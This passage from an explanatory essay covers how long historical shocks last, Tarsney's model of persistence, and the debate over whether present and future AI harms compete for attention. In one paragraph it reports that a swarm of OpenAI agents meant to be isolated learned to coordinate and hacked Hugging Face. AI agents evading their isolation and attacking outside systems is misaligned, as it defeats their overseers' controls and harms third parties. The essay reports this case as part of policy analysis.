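A larger problem is that both studies compare places within one country. If the war had made every Japanese city a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been, each city's share of the population would be unchanged, and Davis and Weinstein would have found no effect. Miguel and Roland acknowledge that they can't measure the war's effect on Vietnam as a whole. They suggest that Vietnam might be much richer today without the war. Income per person in 2005 was about $3,300 in Vietnam, $8,700 in Thailand and $16,500 in Malaysia, though the three countries differ in many other ways. Miguel and Roland also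 found signs that the government invested more in heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s, so those regions may have recovered partly at the expense of the rest.

Recovery has not happened everywhere, either. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) links American bombing to slower economic growth in Laos, which is still one of the world's poorest countries. According to *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a review of this research, West German cities regained their populations much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities did not follow this pattern. Both halves of Germany had been bombed, but they had different governments and economic systems afterwards.

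Quick recovery weakens the long-term case for near-term work. Hiroshima lost a fifth of its people and two-thirds of its built-up area, yet returned to its old trend within about twenty years. A smaller disaster there in 1945 would therefore probably have made little difference to the city's size in 1965, though it would still have been terrible for the people who lived through it.

### Effects that lasted for centuries

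Other research suggests that some harms last much longer. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nathan Nunn used shipping records and documents about where enslaved people came from to estimate how many people traders took from each African country between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people for their size tended to be the poorest in 2000. Earlier poverty does not seem to explain this pattern, because Nunn found that the areas that lost the most people had generally been more prosperous than others.

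Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon later suggested that mistrust was one way the damage could have lasted. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), they used modern surveys to show that people whose ancestors' ethnic groups lost more members to the trade are less likely to trust their neighbours, relatives and local government. During the trade, people often had good reason to fear that someone they knew would kidnap or sell them. Parents who learned not to trust others may have passed that distrust on to their children.

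Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn argue in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) that an even older difference, whether a society farmed with ploughs or hoes, still affects gender roles. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so in societies that used ploughs, men did more of the farming and women worked more at home. Among their descendants today, attitudes to women are less equal and fewer women are in paid work and politics. Attitudes differ in the same way among immigrants' children raised in a single country, such as the United States, which suggests that families pass them on.

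But many societies kept using ploughs until recently, so these attitudes didn't have to survive for thousands of years without their original cause. Forced labour in Peru is a better test, because it ended two centuries ago. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, the Spanish made communities in a large area of the Andes send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell compared districts just inside the mita's boundary with districts just outside it. Households inside now consume about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about six percentage points higher.

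Dell traces much of this to institutions. Spain limited large private estates inside the boundary because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Landowners outside it grew powerful enough to get roads built, which helped them sell their crops. The districts inside still have worse roads and more subsistence farmers. Bombs in Japan mostly destroyed things that people knew how to replace and wanted to replace, whereas the mita influenced who owned land and who could demand public spending. Those differences continued after the forced labour stopped.

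Thorstad points out that most of the events behind effects like these were also hugely important at the time.

### Whether geography exaggerates the evidence

These findings may also be less certain than they look. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly pointed out that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. Two nearby districts usually share a climate, a language and a government, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated districts would.

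Suppose a researcher compares 100 districts in ten valleys, and the districts in each valley are almost identical. The researcher has only about ten independent observations. Because that is a tenth as many as the usual calculation assumes, the true margin of error is larger by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. A result that seemed to be four standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance, is then only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance quite often.

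Kelly took 27 published studies and replaced the historical cause in each one with random numbers, generated so that neighbouring places got similar values. In most cases, the random numbers explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he applied basic checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

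One reply is that the better studies don't just compare distant places. Dell compares districts that lie close together on either side of a boundary, so they share most of their geography. Alesina and his co-authors compare children who grew up in the same country. This second defence is weaker than it seems, because the children's ancestors came from countries that resembled their neighbours. Kelly also found that studies with more sophisticated designs generally did no better in his checks than simple comparisons. Timothy Conley and Kelly (2025) propose further ways for researchers to avoid mistaking these geographical patterns for evidence.

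Kelly's criticism is less of a threat to studies that found recovery. When Miguel and Roland used a method that allows for similarities between nearby districts, their results hardly changed. But a larger margin of error would also make it harder to rule out lasting damage. If Kelly is right, researchers know less about persistence than either group of studies suggests, and failing to find lasting effects is only weak evidence that there are none.

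### Losing people and losing institutions

The dependence claim is usually about much worse disasters than the loss of a few cities. The Black Death is the closest Europe has come to such a disaster. Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama estimate in *Pandemics, Places, and Populations* that it killed about 40% of Europeans between 1347 and 1352. The average city took about two centuries to regain its pre-plague population, far longer than Hiroshima, which could draw people from the rest of Japan.

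Europe kept most of its institutions, though, and the survivors still knew how to run its churches, courts and farms. Because workers were scarce, they could often demand higher wages, and England's rulers passed a law in 1351 to stop them. Over the following centuries, serfdom declined in much of western Europe but became harsher in much of the east. Historians disagree about why, but the deaths alone can't explain the difference. Differences in the power of landlords, towns and rulers probably mattered a great deal.

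Humanity could in principle recover from a large loss of people if enough survived. If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of today's population, about 800,000 people would remain. At 2% growth a year, the population would return to 8 billion in roughly 465 years. At 0.1%, closer to the growth rate of farming societies before industry, it would take more than 9,000 years. Recovery time therefore depends heavily on whether the survivors keep modern medicine and farming, which depends partly on institutions.

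Luisa Rodriguez considered losses on this scale in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). She thought that extinction would be unlikely to follow directly, even if 99.99% of people died. One reason she gave is that so many dead people would leave behind food and tools, giving the survivors time to learn to feed themselves. Her argument relies on plausible scenarios, since nobody has observed such a collapse.

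Avoiding extinction doesn't guarantee a good future. In *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), Haydn Belfield considers the possibility that survivors of a collapse never rebuild an industrial society, or build a crueller one.

Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how states and empires fell, argues that ordinary people were sometimes better off after a collapse, because many early states ruled by violence and lived off their subjects. Most people were also already farming or herding and could carry on after the state fell. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because most people now depend on distant suppliers and governments have nuclear weapons. If he is right, the fall of Rome is a poor guide to what would happen if today's institutions failed, and the claim that the long term depends on the short term is more plausible now than it would have been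 2,000 years ago.

### A model of how long differences last

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) offers a simple way to work out how much persistence matters. He supposes there are two ways later events can cancel a difference made now. If a country abolishes the death penalty in 2030, a new government may bring it back in 2060. Or the country might have abolished it in 2060 anyway. In both cases, the campaign for abolition made a difference for only 30 years.

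Suppose such events happen at a constant rate, r. The chance that the difference lasts at least t years is then e^(−rt), and on average it lasts 1/r years.

If r is 1% a year, the difference lasts 100 years on average. It has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years, as does a patient donor's fund with the same yearly risk. If r is 0.01% a year, the difference lasts 10,000 years on average, with a 99% chance of lasting a century and a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

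Suppose that a reform does one unit of good in every year that it lasts. If it has a 1% chance of ending each year, it will do 100 units on average, 63 of them in the first century. If the chance is 0.01%, it will do 10,000 units on average, about 9,900 of them after the first century. Strong longtermism requires the best options to do much more good in the long term than in the near term. The reform could meet that requirement at 0.01%, but at 1% it would do more good in the near term unless later years were worth much more than earlier ones.

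Later years could well be worth more if the population grows. Tarsney allows for this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk of extinction, and he counts only its benefits after the year 3022, a thousand years after he wrote.

He chose most of his numbers to make the second option look bad. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, it would raise the chance of reaching 3022 by only one percentage point. The $1 million buys a proportionate share of that effort, which raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14. If people stay on Earth, he assumes that they will enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life every year, roughly as they do now. With r at 1%, the expected benefit is

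6 billion × 100 × 2 × 10^−14 = 0.012 years of healthy life

For the case where people settle space instead, he assumes that they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, so whether the difference lasts matters much more.

| Rate of cancelling events, r | Average duration | Healthy years gained if people stay on Earth | Healthy years gained if people settle space |
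|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 100 years | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.01% a year | 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% a year | 1 million years | 120 | 470 billion |

At 1%, public health does more than 800,000 times as much good as reducing the risk of extinction, whether or not people leave Earth. At 0.01%, reducing the risk of extinction does about three times as much good as public health if people settle space, but about 1/8,000 as much if they don't.

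The result also depends on how much difference the money makes at the start. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI, $1 million would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 100 million. If humanity then survived until 3022, the money would be 500,000 times as effective as Tarsney supposes. Even without space settlement, the gain would be about 6,000 years of healthy life if r is 1% and 600,000 if r is 0.01%. Spending the money on public health would still do more good at the higher rate, but only about a sixtieth as much at the lower rate. A strong longtermist who expects humanity to stay on Earth therefore needs to assume either a very low r or a project much more effective than the one Tarsney imagines.

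Nobody knows what r is, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty favours the long term. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is as low as 0.0001%. On those odds, reducing the risk of extinction is worth about 47 times as much as public health. But the chance that people settle space, r is that low and the $1 million saves humanity is only about 1 in 50 billion billion. Tarsney finds it reasonable to worry about basing a decision on such a tiny probability, although he thinks the case for longtermism survives his test if people are willing to maximise expected value.

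The rate probably also differs between kinds of work. Tarsney suggests that reforms to institutions and values may have a higher r than efforts to prevent extinction, because later people can more easily undo a reform or achieve it themselves. If humanity died out, another intelligent species would have to replace it, and he thinks the chance of that is no more than about one in a million a year. Along with the relay calculation, this is a reason to doubt that an ordinary reform will help people thousands of years from now.

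### How far the evidence reaches

The historical studies can help rule out high values of r, but they can't distinguish between the low values that matter most to longtermists. The mita's effect, for example, seems to have lasted 200 years after the mita ended. The chance of an effect lasting that long would be about 14% if r were 1%, 98% if r were 0.01%, and 99.8% if r were 0.001%. Finding such an effect therefore favours 0.01% over 1% by about seven to one, but barely helps to distinguish 0.01% from 0.001%. To do that, researchers would need to follow many effects for something like 10,000 years, and written records go back only about 5,000.

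Even the seven to one is probably too generous. Researchers look for old events that still seem to matter, and thousands of others have left no trace that anyone would think to study. Effects can also shrink gradually, whereas in the model they last at full strength until something cancels them. If the mita's effect on consumption was twice as large in 1812 as it is now, and it keeps halving every 200 years, it will have almost vanished by the year 4000.

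The evidence of recovery is limited in a different way, because every place in these studies could get help from elsewhere. The Japanese cities that escaped serious bombing held 37% of the urban population and could send people and goods to the bombed ones. Vietnam's government could move money between regions, and foreign donors helped to rebuild. After a global collapse, there would be nobody outside to send migrants, seed or engineers. Hiroshima's recovery is good evidence that a functioning country can rebuild a city, but very weak evidence that survivors could rebuild a country after a worldwide catastrophe.

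## Whether present and future harms from AI compete for attention

People who work on AI policy have argued for years about whether warnings of a future catastrophe distract from the harm that AI is already doing. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed the business professor Ethan Mollick, who worries that they do. He said people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that if they panic about it, they won't be able to discuss anything else, such as how to encourage employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them.

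If he is right, the total amount of attention is fixed, and work on present harms and work on future ones would compete for it even if each made the other more valuable.

### What each side puts first

People who put present harms first point to what AI systems already do, such as rejecting job applicants unfairly, helping governments watch their citizens and taking over people's work. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the example of Lavender, a tool that the Israeli army used in Gaza to draw up lists of people to kill, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Lavender did what its operators wanted, so research on making AI obey people would not have saved anyone on those lists. The article also objects that talk of machines escaping control helps everyone avoid thinking about the people who give the orders.

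Some critics add that the wealthy decide which dangers get attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich parties in the global North try to reduce future suffering while ignoring people suffering elsewhere today.

People who put catastrophe first usually accept that these harms are real. They care more about scale, and about whether the harm can be put right afterwards. A government can compensate people whom a biased program has wronged, which would be impossible after extinction. Some of them also think the danger is close. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% in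 the next ten years.

A 10% chance that AI kills 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than any present harm from AI has caused. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected deaths fall to eight. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls predictions of such a catastrophe absurd fantasies and thinks the constant focus on them has made things worse. Part of the dispute is therefore about how likely the catastrophe is, and people who agreed on that would disagree much less overall.

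The quarrel became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, some of the letter's fiercest critics were themselves researchers working on the dangers of AI, but they thought it neglected harms that companies were already causing. The debate has more than two camps, though, and McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies in *The AI safety debate is confusing*.

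### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that researchers were using these two labels for four separate differences:

- how capable an AI system must be to cause the harm
- how far into the future the effects reach
- how certain the harm is
- how extreme it is

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a harm can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. The table applies the four questions to some examples.

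| Harm | AI required | How long effects last | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software rejects qualified people | Today's systems | Years, perhaps longer | Well documented | Serious for those rejected |
| A government uses AI surveillance to stay in power | Today's systems | Possibly generations | The surveillance is real, but its lasting effect is a guess | Affects a whole country |
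| AI takes control from humanity | Probably more advanced systems | Permanent | Experts disagree widely | Affects everyone |

The surveillance example fits neither label well, because it needs no new technology but could shape a country for a very long time. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting cases like this, and placed most of their own work there.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also gave an example of people arguing past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to answer the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced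 AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he was questioning whether the worry was useful more than when advanced AI would arrive.

People's priorities also depend on their moral views. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first may work on AI and global fairness whatever they believe about extinction.

The labels fit even less well now than in 2020. If Coxon is right, extinction could come before a child starting school today finishes, which would make it a near-term event even by the standards of AI policy. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, learned to coordinate and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. A danger that many people had considered futuristic had already affected a real company.

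### Whether present harms can add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers have tried to join work on present and future harms from AI. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for this in a short 2019 article. In its summary on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, they call the division into two camps "a mistake" and say the connections between the two perspectives deserve more attention.

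*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that present harms from AI could make other dangers worse. For example, AI-generated lies that persuade people to refuse a vaccine would make a pandemic harder to stop, even if AI played no part in causing it.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) takes this idea further. People usually imagine a decisive AI catastrophe, in which one extremely powerful system suddenly destroys humanity or takes control. She contrasts this with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

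Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. People censor themselves because governments are watching them, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. None of these problems would end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who already distrust each other. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

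The earlier damage might matter because it could make the world less likely to recover from later shocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world suffers one severe shock every ten years and has a 0.1% chance of never recovering from each. The chance of permanent collapse over a century is then about 1%. If accumulated harms raise the chance of not recovering from each shock to 1%, the chance of permanent collapse over a century rises to about 9.6%. Preventing those harms would matter a great deal to a longtermist, even if no AI system ever tried to take over.

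Nobody has measured either probability, and Kasirzadeh doesn't try to. The trigger in her scenario could also ruin even a healthy society, which makes it hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute.

She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID did. COVID shows how quickly a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that such shocks are permanent, because the world economy was growing again by 2021. The bombed cities of Japan and Vietnam give her argument some indirect support, because they could rely on outside help to recover, and that help would be missing after a worldwide collapse.

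Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a reason to improve monitoring. She proposes central controls on the most advanced AI, like those on nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators who watch particular sectors and share what they find. She also thinks methods developed for social harms can help with existential ones, and vice versa. Researchers first tried to make AI decisions easier to interpret because of social harms, and related techniques now help people who worry about existential harms.

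Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks could contribute to an existential catastrophe, so even if she is right, only some present harms matter for this reason. Hiring software that rejects thousands of qualified people does them a serious injustice, but it may hardly affect whether society could survive a blackout. If the goal of funding work against such software were to protect human survival, funders would have reason to spend the money on power grids first.

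People who disagree about the dangers of AI may find it easier to agree on remedies than on a theory of the risk. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical that AI will act on motives of its own, but accepts that governments and criminals could use it to do terrible damage. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than either side supposes. A hospital that secures its computers, for example, is safer from both a criminal and a runaway AI agent.

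### How warnings could distract people

Critics of warnings about existential risk from AI often say that the warnings distract from present harms, but don't explain how. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out how this might happen. In one version, the warnings increase hype and investment in AI, which draw attention away from the harm AI is doing today.

Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the rapid progress that followed may have caused the warnings. More investment could also lead journalists and regulators to look harder at present harms. In another version of the argument, technology executives are the distraction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but questions whether existential warnings made those executives prominent.

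Some people go further and suspect that AI companies want to distract the public. Alexander (2026) rejects this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no ties to companies, in which over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

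This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. But Mollick doesn't accuse anyone of a plot, and his complaint would still apply if every researcher in the survey were honest, because sincere warnings can also distract people.

Both worries may also get little attention. The Nation quotes a finding that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but only about half a percent of respondents in Gallup's polls name AI or computer technology as the most important issue. If people rarely think about AI, concern about job losses and concern about extinction could both grow by drawing attention from other issues rather than from each other.

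### The experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

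In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the answers might reflect both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. In the second experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately, and in the third they asked both of these questions and the original one. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed participants' average ratings.

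| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

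The headlines made people more worried about an existential catastrophe and, in the first experiment, slightly more worried about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which may have happened because losing a job seems less important just after reading about the end of humanity.

The fall could also be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would typically look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

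The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 instead. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans, but a small one is possible.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* presents the experiments as support for the claim in its title. They better support the weaker conclusion that reading about extinction doesn't greatly reduce concern about immediate harms. Only the first experiment clearly showed an increase in that concern. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that public debate should not be "either-or".

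People can become more concerned about one harm without becoming less concerned about another, but their time is limited. Suppose they rate their concern about immediate harms at 4 out of 5 and about existential harms at 2.5 (both invented starting points), and divide an hour of discussion in the same proportion. Immediate harms get about 37 minutes. Adding the effects from the first experiment raises the ratings to 4.18 and 2.78. Immediate harms then get about 36 minutes, a minute less than before, even though people are more concerned about them.

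That is a small loss from one set of headlines, and months of news coverage might have a larger effect or none. A parliament could also react quite differently from a survey participant. If it has time for only one inquiry into AI and devotes it to extinction risk, immediate harms get none of that time.

Concern about present harms can also draw attention away from future ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how it involves them. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that more familiar harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise more concern. A campaigner who fears extinction might therefore win more supporters by talking about jobs. But those supporters may want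 retraining schemes, which would not help control a dangerous model.

### Money, staff and laws

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's findings don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These are harder to spread across present and future harms than concern is. An engineer who spends the year testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon can't spend the same year checking welfare software for bias.

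The Ford Foundation increased its funding for two groups concerned with present harms from AI after warnings of extinction first attracted wide attention in 2023. In 2021 it had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Two grants are a very small sample, and nobody knows what these groups would have received without the warnings.

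Governments' behaviour in 2023 was more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, devoted three of its four discussions of risk to subjects connected with catastrophe. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with present harms. The summit lasted only two days, so it had to leave out subjects that a long executive order could include.

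The European Union's AI Act is a more recent test, because it has separate timetables for powerful models and for risky uses of AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

The duties for many high-risk uses were due to begin in the same month. These uses include employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. But an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A job applicant rejected by biased software must therefore wait another sixteen months for this protection, while the Commission can already act against the company that made the underlying model.

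Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says the delay is meant to give policymakers more time to write standards, tools and guidelines. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also cites the wish to have standards ready before companies must comply. Neither source says that work on future harms held back work on present ones, though it looks that way. Showing that it did would require evidence that the experts who could have finished the standards were working on general-purpose models instead.

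A rival explanation is that both aims were competing with a third, simplifying the rules for business. Cooley, another law firm, lists simplification among the purposes of the changes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law also addressed present harms by prohibiting more categories of AI, including systems that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

The two timetables don't neatly separate present harms from future ones, either. The rules on general-purpose models also cover copyright, a present concern for writers and artists. The postponed duties also apply to AI in critical infrastructure, and Kasirzadeh's imagined catastrophe begins with an attack on power grids, so a longtermist who finds her argument convincing also has reason to regret the delay.
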